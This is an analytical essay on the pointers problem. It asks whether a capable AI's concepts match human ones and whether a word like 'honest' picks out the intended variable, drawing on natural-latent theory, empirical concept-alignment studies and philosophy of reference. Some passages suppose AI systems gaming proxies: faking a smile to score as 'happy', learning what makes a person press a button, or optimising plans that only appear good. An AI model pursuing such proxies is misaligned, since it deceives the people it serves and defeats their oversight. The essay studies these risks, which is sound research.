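A word can help an AI find the intended goal only if the AI has a variable that matches it. Premise 1 is that a capable AI will have one. The main theoretical reason to expect this is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth developed alongside his work on the pointers problem. The hypothesis is that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same concepts when they learn about the same environment, because some ways of summarising that environment are far more useful than others. If so, an AI would have a concept of a tree for much the same reasons people do.

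Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite evidence that an AI's variables may match human concepts. Babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is far too little information to single out one meaning among all conceivable ones, so a baby must have found most of the likely candidates before hearing the word. Researchers also find features inside neural networks that people recognise, and networks trained separately are often similar enough inside for engineers to merge them. But none of this guarantees that an AI will have a match for any particular human concept. Two models can predict the same observations with entirely different latent variables, a difficulty the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent can be sure of avoiding it.

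### What the theorem guarantees

Take a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a closed container, and consider two chunks of it that are some distance apart. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk's molecules reveal practically nothing more about the other's. A variable with both properties is a natural latent. Writing X₁ and X₂ for the two parts of the system and L for the latent variable, the conditions are

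P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition, mediation, requires the parts to be independent given L. The second, redundancy, requires L to be recoverable from either part alone. Small parts often fail the second condition. For example, one roll of a loaded die reveals little about how it is loaded, but 500 rolls reveal a lot, so the loading is approximately a natural latent over the first 500 rolls and the next 500.

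The theorem concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent variable, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. Anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could then work out the value of hers.

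If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable on their own, then her variable is among the things they have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine hers too. Conversely, Bob is free to use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since conditioning on either one trivially makes the two parts independent. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of whichever he uses only if each part alone determines it.

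Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for error, measured in bits of entropy (a fair coin toss has one bit). Knowing Bob's variable leaves uncertainty about Alice's of at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. Knowing the second batch leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result, so knowing the exact bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair.

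The same arithmetic applies to the smile example, where the friend's happiness starts out uncertain by one bit. Suppose the observer relies on a smile and a tone of voice, each 90% reliable and independent of the other given the friend's happiness. Either sign alone leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the theorem allows up to 0.94 bits of mismatch, which is almost no guarantee. With two groups of nine such signs, each group leaves about 0.005 bits and the limit falls below 0.01 bits. If happiness shows in many independent ways, it should be recoverable from any model that accounts for those signs, including one of hormones and firing neurons. This eases Wentworth's dilemma for concepts like happiness, because an AI could keep its own better model without losing what the person values.

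However, the theorem requires the two agents to agree in their predictions about the parts of the world in question. An observer who has never heard of action B, which produces smiles whatever the friend feels, makes different predictions about smiles from an AI that knows of it. So the theorem's guarantee doesn't hold when the AI knows something relevant that the person doesn't.

A human concept can also be a function of the AI's variables without being one of them. A detailed model of a brain might determine whether the friend is happy without containing any single variable for happiness, and the theorem does not supply the function that would compute happiness from the model. The theorem guarantees a one-to-one correspondence only if both agents' variables are natural latents. Even then, it does not settle whether a word refers to the AI's variable.

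### Friendship, honesty and chairs

Gretta Duleba (2026), in *A Test Suite for Concepts*, complained that Wentworth and Lorell had developed the theory using too few kinds of concept. Their usual examples are gases, dogs, trees, teacups and biased coins. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness, although much of the debate about alignment concerns concepts like these. Duleba also wanted them to explain more precisely how the mathematics applies to their examples.

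Duleba proposed a list of test cases, like the tests programmers run on new code. It starts with balls in general, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges, and a container of gas. Next come dogs and a particular dog, Fido, and the list ends with monogamy and consciousness, which relate much less directly to states of matter. Duleba left verbs, adjectives and mathematical concepts for later.

Readers suggested harder cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction, because rocking chairs, stools and airplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Another proposed honesty and asked whether someone who sets a poisoned trap for ants is being dishonest. Most people would say no, apparently because they don't see ants as something they communicate with, and the reader worried that a superintelligent AI might see humans the same way. A third replied that the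 word "honesty" implies approval, so people hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest even when it otherwise fits the description.

Value concepts such as honesty could still be natural latents, but over what people say and do rather than over matter. The judgements that any large group of speakers makes about honesty would largely predict another group's, and a model that had to predict both would benefit from a variable that explained the agreement. But the variable that best explains it may be "what people call honest", which is the mistaken hypothesis in Demski's example of the AI that learns about bridge-building. The theory has yet to show that a value concept and people's use of its name are separate variables.

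### Defining a concept and using it

Researchers have also compared models with people directly, most simply by asking both which things belong to a category. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) used classic psychological data on categories such as birds and furniture, in which people treat a robin as a more typical bird than a bat. Language models broadly reproduced the human categories but missed finer distinctions within them.

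Questions about ordinary members of a category may be too easy, because a model's training text is full of statements that cars are vehicles. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, therefore asked questions such as whether an olive is a vehicle. They took objects from a study by Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, paired them with both right and wrong categories, and put the same questions to people. Some models classed "words" as a vehicle or as clothing, called several vegetables fruit, and counted objects from other categories as weapons. The researchers also showed that such mismatches lead to problematic behaviour with implications for safety. For example, a model that counts the wrong objects as weapons could misapply a rule about weapons, even if it handled every ordinary case correctly.

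*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests for a different failure, "potemkin understanding", in which a model passes an exam on a concept it lacks. Exams work on people because anyone who can define a haiku can normally recognise and write one. They may not work on a model whose misunderstandings are unlike any that people have. The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the two words didn't rhyme.

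The study covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Seven models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the researchers asked the model to classify examples, generate new ones, and edit existing ones so that they did or did not fit the concept. In another test, a model generated an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept and later had to classify it as one or the other.

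The published error rates are doubled wherever a guess would be right half the time, so that 1 means no better than chance. The critique *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* undid the doubling, and the table below gives undoubled error rates throughout.

| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when generating | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
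| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| o1-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 8% |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | not tested | 1.5% |

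These error rates are high for models that can nearly always define the concept. But one task was to classify comments from an internet forum, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define "sunk cost fallacy" misclassify them. They argued from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. Also, the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

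Models trained to reason at length before answering contradicted themselves much less often. DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with its own examples 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3. But the reasoning models did no better on a test in which each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and then graded the answers. R1's error rate on that test was 25%, and V3's was 19%. The test also asked models to write slightly wrong answers on purpose, so some of the errors may come from models failing to make the intended mistake.

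For premise 1, it matters whether the errors mean that the model has no matching variable. Eshuijs and colleagues (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that behaviour alone cannot settle this. An error might occur because the right circuitry is missing, inactive, misapplied, or overridden by something else in the network. People who can explain a task can usually do it, often by following their own explanation, but this link is weaker in language models. Researchers who examined how Claude did one calculation found that it had not used the sound method it described. GPT-4o's verdict on its own rhyme is similar evidence, since the model had some way to tell which words rhyme but did not use it while writing.

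Some newer models still show a gap between what they can describe and what they do. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on a market game in which sellers choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 18.5% to 33.3% of cases, depending on the instructions, but carried one out in only 1 of 135. The later GPT-5-mini carried one out in 7.4% to 25.9%. Asking either model what a good strategy was would have told a trainer little about how it would play.

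### What a concept brings to mind

Tests of definitions and categories have right answers, but a concept like justice also has characteristic associations. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared these associations across 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It repeated, with the models, an experiment in which people see an abstract noun and list the properties or situations that come to mind. The study sorted the answers for 293 nouns into four kinds: sensory or bodily, emotional or internal, social, and merely verbal. It then measured how closely the mix for each noun matched the human mix.

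The best model reached a correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and the other two leading models 0.26 each. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Larger models did no better. Results were similar in a second experiment with different words and categories, where the best model scored 0.37 and the human figure was 0.92.

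The results changed when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models directly. People had rated 751 nouns for how strongly they relate to each of 14 things, such as emotion, morality or colour. The best model's answers correlated with these ratings at 0.76, close to the estimated human ceiling of 0.87, and larger models did better. The researchers also found internal features in two small Gemma 3 models that tracked many of the ratings, typically with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. The models seem to contain much of the human structure but do not use it in the same way when they answer freely.

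This is more favorable to premise 1 than the figure of 0.38 suggests. A person who wants an AI to act justly cares which outcomes it treats as just, and two people can agree about that even if "justice" makes one think of courtrooms and the other of a childhood quarrel. The ratings measure something closer to action than free association does. Free association could still matter if an AI plans by following whatever associations come up first, because it might then consider emotional consequences too rarely.

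People's concepts also differ, which makes it harder to speak of a single human concept. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, measured these differences using a large collection of word associations, in which participants gave the first three words that came to mind for each cue. Durstewitz asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to do the same, 20 times for each of 25 sensitive concepts, including gender, addiction and suicide. A program turned each set of answers into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. For 22 of the 25 concepts, the model's answers were closer to a given person's, on average, than people's answers were to each other's. For suicide, people's answers were closer to each other's than to the model's. Gender and addiction showed no clear difference.

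These results are compatible with the grounding gap. Chlapanis and colleagues compared models with the average of many people, which is very stable, while Durstewitz compared one model with individuals, who vary widely. An answer near a group's average will be closer to most members' answers than those answers are to each other. Durstewitz also found that distances between people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as distances between the model's own answers. Durstewitz's study is a proof of concept with a single model, but it suggests that an AI may have a typical version of a concept and miss what a particular speaker means by it.

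### Whether later models come closer

When asked direct questions, later models mostly match human concepts better than earlier ones. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 all organised meanings in a more human-like way than GPT-3.5 did. Model size explained only about 16% of the variation in similarity. Some differences from people remained. The models most sharply separated living things from other aspects of meaning, whereas people most sharply separated space.

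Developers can also train for a closer match. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a method in November that reorganises a vision model's representations to follow human categories, for example by moving those of two dogs closer together and that of an owl further from that of a truck. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on 66 dimensions of meaning, derived from 4.7 million human judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out. After training, the models agreed better with human judgements of similarity and stayed competitive on standard tests.

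Results from chess are a reason for caution in extrapolating from this. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength, accuracy fell to 50–65%. When the researchers shuffled the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings were no use, concept recognition dropped by a further 10–20%.

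Unlike this network, a language model first learns to predict human writing, and human concepts are plainly useful for that. The more its later training rewards results instead of prediction, the less reason there is to assume that its concepts stay human. Studies of current language models cannot rule out that more capable ones will have less human concepts, and the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts convergence only on concepts that remain useful to a much better predictor.

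### When the AI assumes a person shares its concepts

A mismatch can also arise because the AI understands more than the person does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies this with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what rewards would explain the behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She could reach the bakery's courtyard through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows what it knows will conclude that she prefers fast food.

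The researchers simulated this on small grids. Blocks stood for buildings, and some had notches, shown as pale squares, that a walker could pass through. In the hardest case, the simulated walker preferred a pink goal but treated every block as solid, so it reached the pink goal on only one of three grids. A standard program inferred, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred the yellow goal. A second program accounted for both what the walker wanted and whether it understood notches, and correctly inferred the preference for pink.

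One hundred people then watched the same routes. In the hardest case 70% inferred the right preference, and in the other three cases 98% or 99% did. Across the four cases, their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the second program's and at 0.76 with the standard program's, though four data points are weak evidence. People seem to consider what others understand when they infer what others want.

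Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much a program can lose by ignoring the person's concepts:

loss ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × d

Here R is the largest possible reward or penalty, d is the largest difference between the person's picture of the world and the true one, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. A program that plans far ahead can therefore lose much more from the same misunderstanding, although the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss.

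In a later position paper, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argued more generally that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align values. The earlier experiments support this for an AI that learns from behaviour. They bear less directly on language, because nobody in them speaks. Alice could have prevented the mistake by saying that she would rather go to the bakery. A program could also have told her about the unlocked building, but only if it shared her concept of a bakery and recognised that her map of the city was different from its own.

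### How close a match must be

Duleba says that concepts don't need to match reality very precisely, since an abstraction is supposed to leave out detail. This is true of conversation, where two people who disagree about whether a stool is a chair can still furnish a room together. A loose match is more dangerous when an AI searches many options for the one that best fits its concept.

Suppose a person and an AI agree about 99% of possible plans, and the AI's concept wrongly rates the other 1% highest. If the AI examines n plans at random and picks the one with the top score, it will choose a bad plan whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

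| Plans examined | Probability of choosing one of the misjudged plans |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A better concept delays this failure but doesn't prevent it. If the AI's concept and the human one disagreed on only 0.01% of plans, sampling 500 plans would go wrong about 5% of the time, but sampling 50,000 would go wrong 99% of the time.

This result depends mostly on the assumption about where the disagreements lie. If they were spread evenly over the scores, the top plan would be misjudged only 1% of the time, however many plans the AI examined. But there is some reason to expect them near the top. In the smile example, action B scored higher than making the friend happy for certain, because the observer's way of judging happiness had never been tested on a faked smile. Plans with extraordinary scores tend to be unlike anything people had in mind when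 they learned a concept, just as an olive is unlike anything they had in mind when they learned "vehicle".

Most measurements of conceptual match would miss this because they average over ordinary cases. The error in the natural latents theorem is also an average over such cases. With nine signs of happiness in each group, the error limit of 0.01 bits still allows a wrong answer in about one case in 200, and a search could find those cases.

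The reply is that a sensible AI would not search without restraint for the highest score. It could consider a few plans of the kind competent people make, or ask before doing anything unusual. It could also pick at random from the best tenth of its options, a design that alignment researchers call a quantilizer. In the example, the misjudged 1% would all fall within that tenth, so each choice would have a 10% chance of going wrong, however many plans the AI had examined. Choosing at random from the better half would reduce this to 2%, but the plans would be worse on average.

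This answers the claim that any imperfect match must lead to disaster. But it also makes safety depend on the restraint, which developers have to build in and maintain even when a harder search would produce better results. Training is also a search, over a model's possible behaviours, and researchers have measured over-optimization there. Restraint also doesn't remove the risk from repeated choices. An AI that goes wrong 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one error in 20 decisions, so it also matters whether people can recognise the first bad plan and undo it.

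## What a word picks out when a model reads it

Suppose an AI does have a variable that matches a person's concept of honesty. An instruction to be honest is useful only if the word "honest" picks out that variable and not a similar one. This is premise 2, which two of the readers who answered Ngo in 2020 doubted.

Adam Shimi worried that a person and an AI could use the same word for different things. He drew on Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science who argued that rival theories are hard to compare because the terms they share change meaning from one theory to the other. For example, Newton treated gravity as a force between masses, while Einstein treated it as the curvature of space and time.

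The reader who separated translation from prediction said translation requires the person's variable and the AI's to pick out essentially the same things in the world. Prediction requires much less. A wine merchant with no sense of taste could learn from labels and prices to predict which bottles critics will call elegant, but the predictions would fail if someone switched the labels.

### The own-variables objection

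These doubts concern an AI whose concepts are unusual or shallow. A more general objection, which applies to any AI however human its concepts seem, is that a word can pick out only variables the AI already has.

When a trainer types "honest", software replaces the text with numerical codes for tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each code into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes further vectors from it. Whatever "honest" activates is a state of the network. If the trainer adds that she means real honesty, and not the AI's idea of it, those words are processed the same way and activate more of the network's own states. Examples and pictures also reach the network as numbers. Training has already determined which variable the word activates, and the trainer cannot use further explanation to bypass that variable and point the network to honesty itself.

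According to the objection, the variable may be the right one, but agreement in words could never show that it is. Talk alone could therefore never bring Ngo's person and alien to a shared referent for "happiness", because they might accept all the same sentences and still attach different things to the word.

*Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* describes a practical version of the problem. As in Demski's bridge-building case, an AI meant to learn goodness from examples a person chose may instead learn what gets the person to choose them. It might then favour persuasive marketing, or a series of flashing lights that would have made the person press the button. The post compares this to looking at the pointing finger instead of the object. It proposes an AI that reasons about human intentions and categories to work out what the person was pointing at. According to the own-variables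 objection, that reasoning would also take place among the AI's own variables.

### A permutation of three people

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that even complete agreement about which sentences are true would not settle what the words in them refer to. A world of three people is enough to show why. Ada and Ben are happy, and Cleo is not. Ada trusts only Cleo, and nobody else trusts anyone. We can reinterpret every name and predicate by replacing Ada with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Cleo with Ada in what it refers to.

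| Word | Intended referent | Shifted referent |
|---|---|---|
| "Ada" | Ada | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Cleo |
| "Cleo" | Cleo | Ada |
| "is happy" | Ada and Ben | Ben and Cleo |
| "trusts" | the pair (Ada, Cleo) | the pair (Ben, Ada) |

Every word in the table now refers to something different, but each sentence keeps its truth value. "Ada is happy" is still true because "Ada" now refers to Ben, and Ben is one of the two people to whom "is happy" now applies. "Cleo is happy" is still false. "Ada trusts Cleo" is still true because the names now refer to Ben and Ada, and "trusts" now applies to the pair (Ben, Ada).

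The general proof is short. Let I give the intended referent of each word and let π be the shift. On the shifted interpretation, a sentence of the form "n is P" is true when

π(I(n)) ∈ π(I(P))

and this holds exactly when I(n) ∈ I(P), because π never sends two people to the same person. The same reasoning covers relations such as trust. "Not" and "and" operate on truth values, which have not changed, and "everyone" still covers the same three people. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, so the intended interpretation has five rivals. With ten named objects it has 3,628,799.

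Putnam extended the argument to merely possible situations, so that on the shifted interpretation "is happy" applies to Ada in exactly those situations in which Cleo is happy. This makes the argument less alarming for AI, because a pure permutation never leads an AI to do the wrong thing. An AI that works to make the sentence "Cleo is happy" true has to make Cleo happy on either interpretation, since the shifts in what "Cleo" and "is happy" refer to cancel out.

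An interpretation that does not cancel out is dangerous because it can agree with the intended one on everything that has happened so far and differ on what happens next. For example, "happy" might mean "happy, or smiling because of action B", where B is the trick from the smile example that produces a smile whatever the friend feels. Until somebody carries out B, no true report of the past can distinguish this meaning from the ordinary one. Putnam's argument shows that a list of true sentences cannot rule out such interpretations unless something else helps fix what the words refer to.

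### Causes and natural properties

One candidate for what fixes a word's reference is causation. People say "Ada" because they, or others who taught them the name, have met Ada, so the name refers to her and not to Ben. Putnam had helped develop this theory, but he came to think that it could not answer the permutation argument. He argued that saying "words refer to whatever causes their use" only adds another sentence to interpret, and "causes" can be permuted like any other word. David Lewis and Michael Devitt replied that causation itself is supposed to fix reference, whether or not anyone describes it. They seem to be right, since a heart pumps blood even if the meaning of "pump" is unsettled.

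A more serious difficulty is that every use of a word has many causes. When a woman says that her friend is happy, the causes of her remark include the friend's happiness, the friend's smile, the light reflected from the friend's face, and the parents who taught the woman the word. Anyone defending a causal theory has to explain which of these the word refers to. An AI trainer most needs to know whether it refers to the happiness or the smile.

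Lewis proposed a different constraint. Some properties are more natural than others, meaning that they mark real similarities between things instead of grouping them arbitrarily. Lewis held that, among the interpretations that fit how people use their words, the correct one assigns the more natural properties. Being next in the circle after a happy person is a very unnatural property, and so is being "happy, or smiling because of action B".

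This rules out the wildest rivals if one accepts an objective ranking of properties, which many philosophers do not. It helps less with concepts like honesty, because Lewis measured naturalness by closeness to the fundamental properties of physics, and honesty is far from those. "Says nothing that a fact-checker would mark as false" may be no further away. Natural latents offer a measure that does not start from physics, but a neural network is biased towards whatever its architecture represents easily and its training rewards, which need not be natural by either measure.

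Partial constraints can still rule out many rivals. Suppose something fixes the referent of "trusts" in the three-person world and leaves every other word free. A permutation must now send the pair (Ada, Cleo) to itself, which keeps Ada and Cleo in place and therefore Ben too, so all five rivals are eliminated. But if everybody trusted everybody, fixing "trusts" would eliminate none of them, because every rearrangement would preserve the pattern. Fixing a word helps to the extent that the things connected to it occupy different places in the pattern. Honesty and the appearance of honesty occupy almost the same place, because they have nearly the same causes and effects in most conversations, so fixing other words does little to separate them.

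### Whether a language model's words refer

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies the causal theory to language models. In its example, ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, just as a text message with the same sentence arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but all Luke knows about Peano comes from one article that wrongly credits Peano with the proof. Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's beliefs cannot connect the name to Peano, because his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. The name's history connects it to Peano, because Luke picked it up from people whose use of it leads back to Peano.

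The text that trains a language model has the same sort of history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of experience with apples does not prevent its word "apple" from referring to them. They do not claim to prove that it does, because that depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word.

Their theory also provides an answer to Shimi. People used "water" for H₂O before anyone knew its chemistry, and the discovery did not change what the word meant. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves like water. Before chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but the word would have referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If history fixes reference in this way, Newton and Einstein could both have been talking about gravity, and an AI with a far better theory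 of happiness than ours could still mean happiness by the word.

For an instruction such as "be honest", this kind of reference is easy to get and correspondingly less useful. Suppose someone asks Luke to lay flowers on Peano's grave, and Luke, who believes Peano proved incompleteness, looks up where the man who proved it is buried. He will lay the flowers on Gödel's grave, even though his word "Peano" refers to Peano. In the same way, a model's word "honest" could refer to honesty while the variable that guides its answers tracks a frank tone. The pointers problem is about the variable that guides the answers.

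A model that deferred to others about what a word means would be more useful to a trainer. Most people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but they use "elm" for whatever experts would call an elm, and they accept correction. A model that used "honest" this way would treat its own idea of honesty as provisional.

Mandelkern and Linzen allow that referring with a word might require intending to use it as one's community does. The intention could be slight, since children refer to things without being able to say anything sensible about reference. Luke has this intention and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen consider language models a hard case and leave open whether they have it.

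Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models lack even the slightest intention of this kind. They cite Saul Kripke's remark that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference. They deny that models have such intentions partly because "bat" receives the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. This is true only of the network's first step. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training leads a model to produce vectors that depend on context, so later steps give "bat" a different vector in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

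A second argument from Hattiangadi and Schoubye is harder to dismiss. They imagine a community that speaks English*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the training data were otherwise the same, a model trained on this community's text would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on English. This is close to Putnam's permutation argument, applied to a training set. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that the two models' words refer to different things because they have different histories, as with "water" on the two Earths, but the models would still behave the same way.

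How much this matters depends on whether such a language is realistic. English texts about the sea mention salt and ships because salt and ships are found there. Speakers who used "sea" for deserts would write different texts, unless they also changed the meanings of "salt", "ships" and everything else to match. A reader who can set aside very contrived meanings can therefore learn a good deal about the world from text. Text is less help in distinguishing honesty from similar concepts, because taking "honesty" to mean one of those isn't contrived.

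If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model can be neither honest nor dishonest, because it asserts nothing. On their view, people attribute meaning to its output by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. A trainer could accept this and restate her aim as getting the model to produce text that is true and not misleading when readers interpret it in the usual way. She would still have the same practical problem, because something in the network would have to track what is true and what misleads.

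### Functions that training gives to a network's states

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't appeal to intentions. Their vector grounding problem is the question of how vectors that a network handles purely as numbers could be about anything, independently of how people interpret them. They illustrate it with a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a superintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the patterns in their messages, and then cuts the cable and answers each of them itself. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so its messages about coconuts seem to mean nothing.

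Their answer uses a theory from the philosophy of biology. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is what kept hearts in existence. Similarly, certain neurons in the visual cortex represent edges because they carry information about edges, the brain uses them for that information, and natural selection preserved them for it. If an optical illusion makes these neurons fire when no edge is present, they misrepresent.

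Language models easily meet the requirement to carry information, because information can come through words. Most people know of enriched uranium only through other people's words, and their thoughts are still about uranium. Function is harder to establish, because if a model has only learned to predict text, the function of its internal states seems to concern text. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training changes this. If people reward factually accurate answers, training selects internal states that help make answers true, and success then depends on how the world is. A model that sometimes makes things up can still have such states, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

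They argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in some narrow domains. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on transcripts of the board game Othello, and found that it kept an internal record of the board. When they flipped a piece in that record, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered position.

On this theory, the meaning of "honest" inside a model depends on what training selected for. If the people giving feedback checked answers against the facts, some of the model's states would have the function of tracking truth. Those states would mean something closer to "convincing to a reader" if people rewarded answers that seemed accurate to them.

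*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without referential grounding, an awkward question for Coelho Mollo and Millière's account. They can accept this possibility because they treat impressive performance and genuine meaning as separate matters. Simple organisms can have meaningful internal states, and a complex system may lack them. Sensible answers about honesty therefore do not show that a model's word refers to honesty.

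### Six positions and one instruction

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the positions in this literature by how they answer four yes-or-no questions. He finds that philosophers and computer scientists have defended five of the sixteen possible combinations, and he adds a sixth of his own. The table applies each position to an instruction to be honest.

| Position | What connects "honest" to honesty | Consequence for "be honest" |
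|---|---|---|
| Models have only syntax | Nothing | The instruction changes which words are likely, and readers supply the meaning |
| Models grasp relations between words only | Nothing outside language | The model can infer that honesty excludes lying, but "lying" is also only a word to it |
| Structure gives words reference | A place in a structure that maps onto the world | The instruction works if the structure separates honesty from its near neighbours |
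| Chains of communication give words reference | The history of the word | The word refers to honesty even if the model misjudges what is honest |
| Only chatbots refer, because people have given them feedback | The history of the feedback | The result depends on what the feedback rewarded |
| Structure and history both contribute (Søgaard) | Both | History can fix the referent while structure guides the model's judgements |

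Søgaard counts Coelho Mollo and Millière among those who hold that only chatbots refer, though their argument about Othello-GPT now allows some reference before any feedback. He objects that a model might already be so good at dialogue that feedback changes none of its weights. The models before and after feedback would then be identical, yet on this view only the one after feedback would refer. Copies of both could circulate online, and nobody could tell from the files which ones understood language. Søgaard calls this absurd. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a similar result. They say that if a randomly initialised network happened to have exactly the weights of a trained one, its states would represent nothing.

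A trainer need not take sides, because two identical copies will respond to "be honest" in the same way, and a difference in reference between them cannot help her decide which one to use. In another of Søgaard's examples, which is more relevant to her decision, two models with the same training text but different starting weights both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on the word "slams" and the other on the name "Benny". Their words have the same history, so a purely historical theory gives no reason to think that either model understands the sentence better, even though the two would behave differently if the sentence named somebody else.

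The evidence for structure is therefore the most relevant to premise 2. Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries without using any translations, by lining up the vectors that models learned separately from two languages, which would be impossible if the vectors were arranged arbitrarily. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that claiming two collections share a structure says almost nothing, since one can always define relations on the second to match those on the first. Søgaard answers that a model's distances are fixed in advance and that many of its relations are recognisable, such as distance in time or membership of a kind. Fixing the relations rules out ones invented to produce a match, as fixing "trusts" did for the three people.

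However, these studies compare a model with another representation, such as a second language, a set of images or recordings of brain activity. Søgaard calls such a match weak reference, and distinguishes it from strong reference to the world itself. The difference may hardly matter for colours. For honesty, the other representation would be people's judgements about who is honest, and a skilled liar could mislead both the people and the model.

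### Whether human listeners do any better

The parity reply to the own-variables objection is that human listeners are in the same position. When a person hears "honest", the word activates a variable in their own brain, and nobody can check that variable against honesty itself. People still understand one another well enough to make promises and run courts. If the objection proved that nobody can tell an AI to be honest, it would also prove that nobody can tell a child to be honest.

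Philosophers raised this worry before language models existed. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued that if the meaning of each word depends on its links to all the others, no two people mean the same thing by any word, and so nobody understands anybody else. Rapaport, in *What Did You Mean by That?*, answers that people deal with such differences by negotiating meanings. When they notice a misunderstanding, they ask what the other person meant and adjust.

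The parity reply defeats the objection as a proof of impossibility, but it does not show that a model understands as well as a person does, because people share more than language. Someone who hears the word "pain" has felt pain, with a nervous system much like the speaker's. Most children learn what honesty is partly by lying, getting caught and finding out how other people feel about it. Two people in the same room can both see whether one of them fetched the butter.

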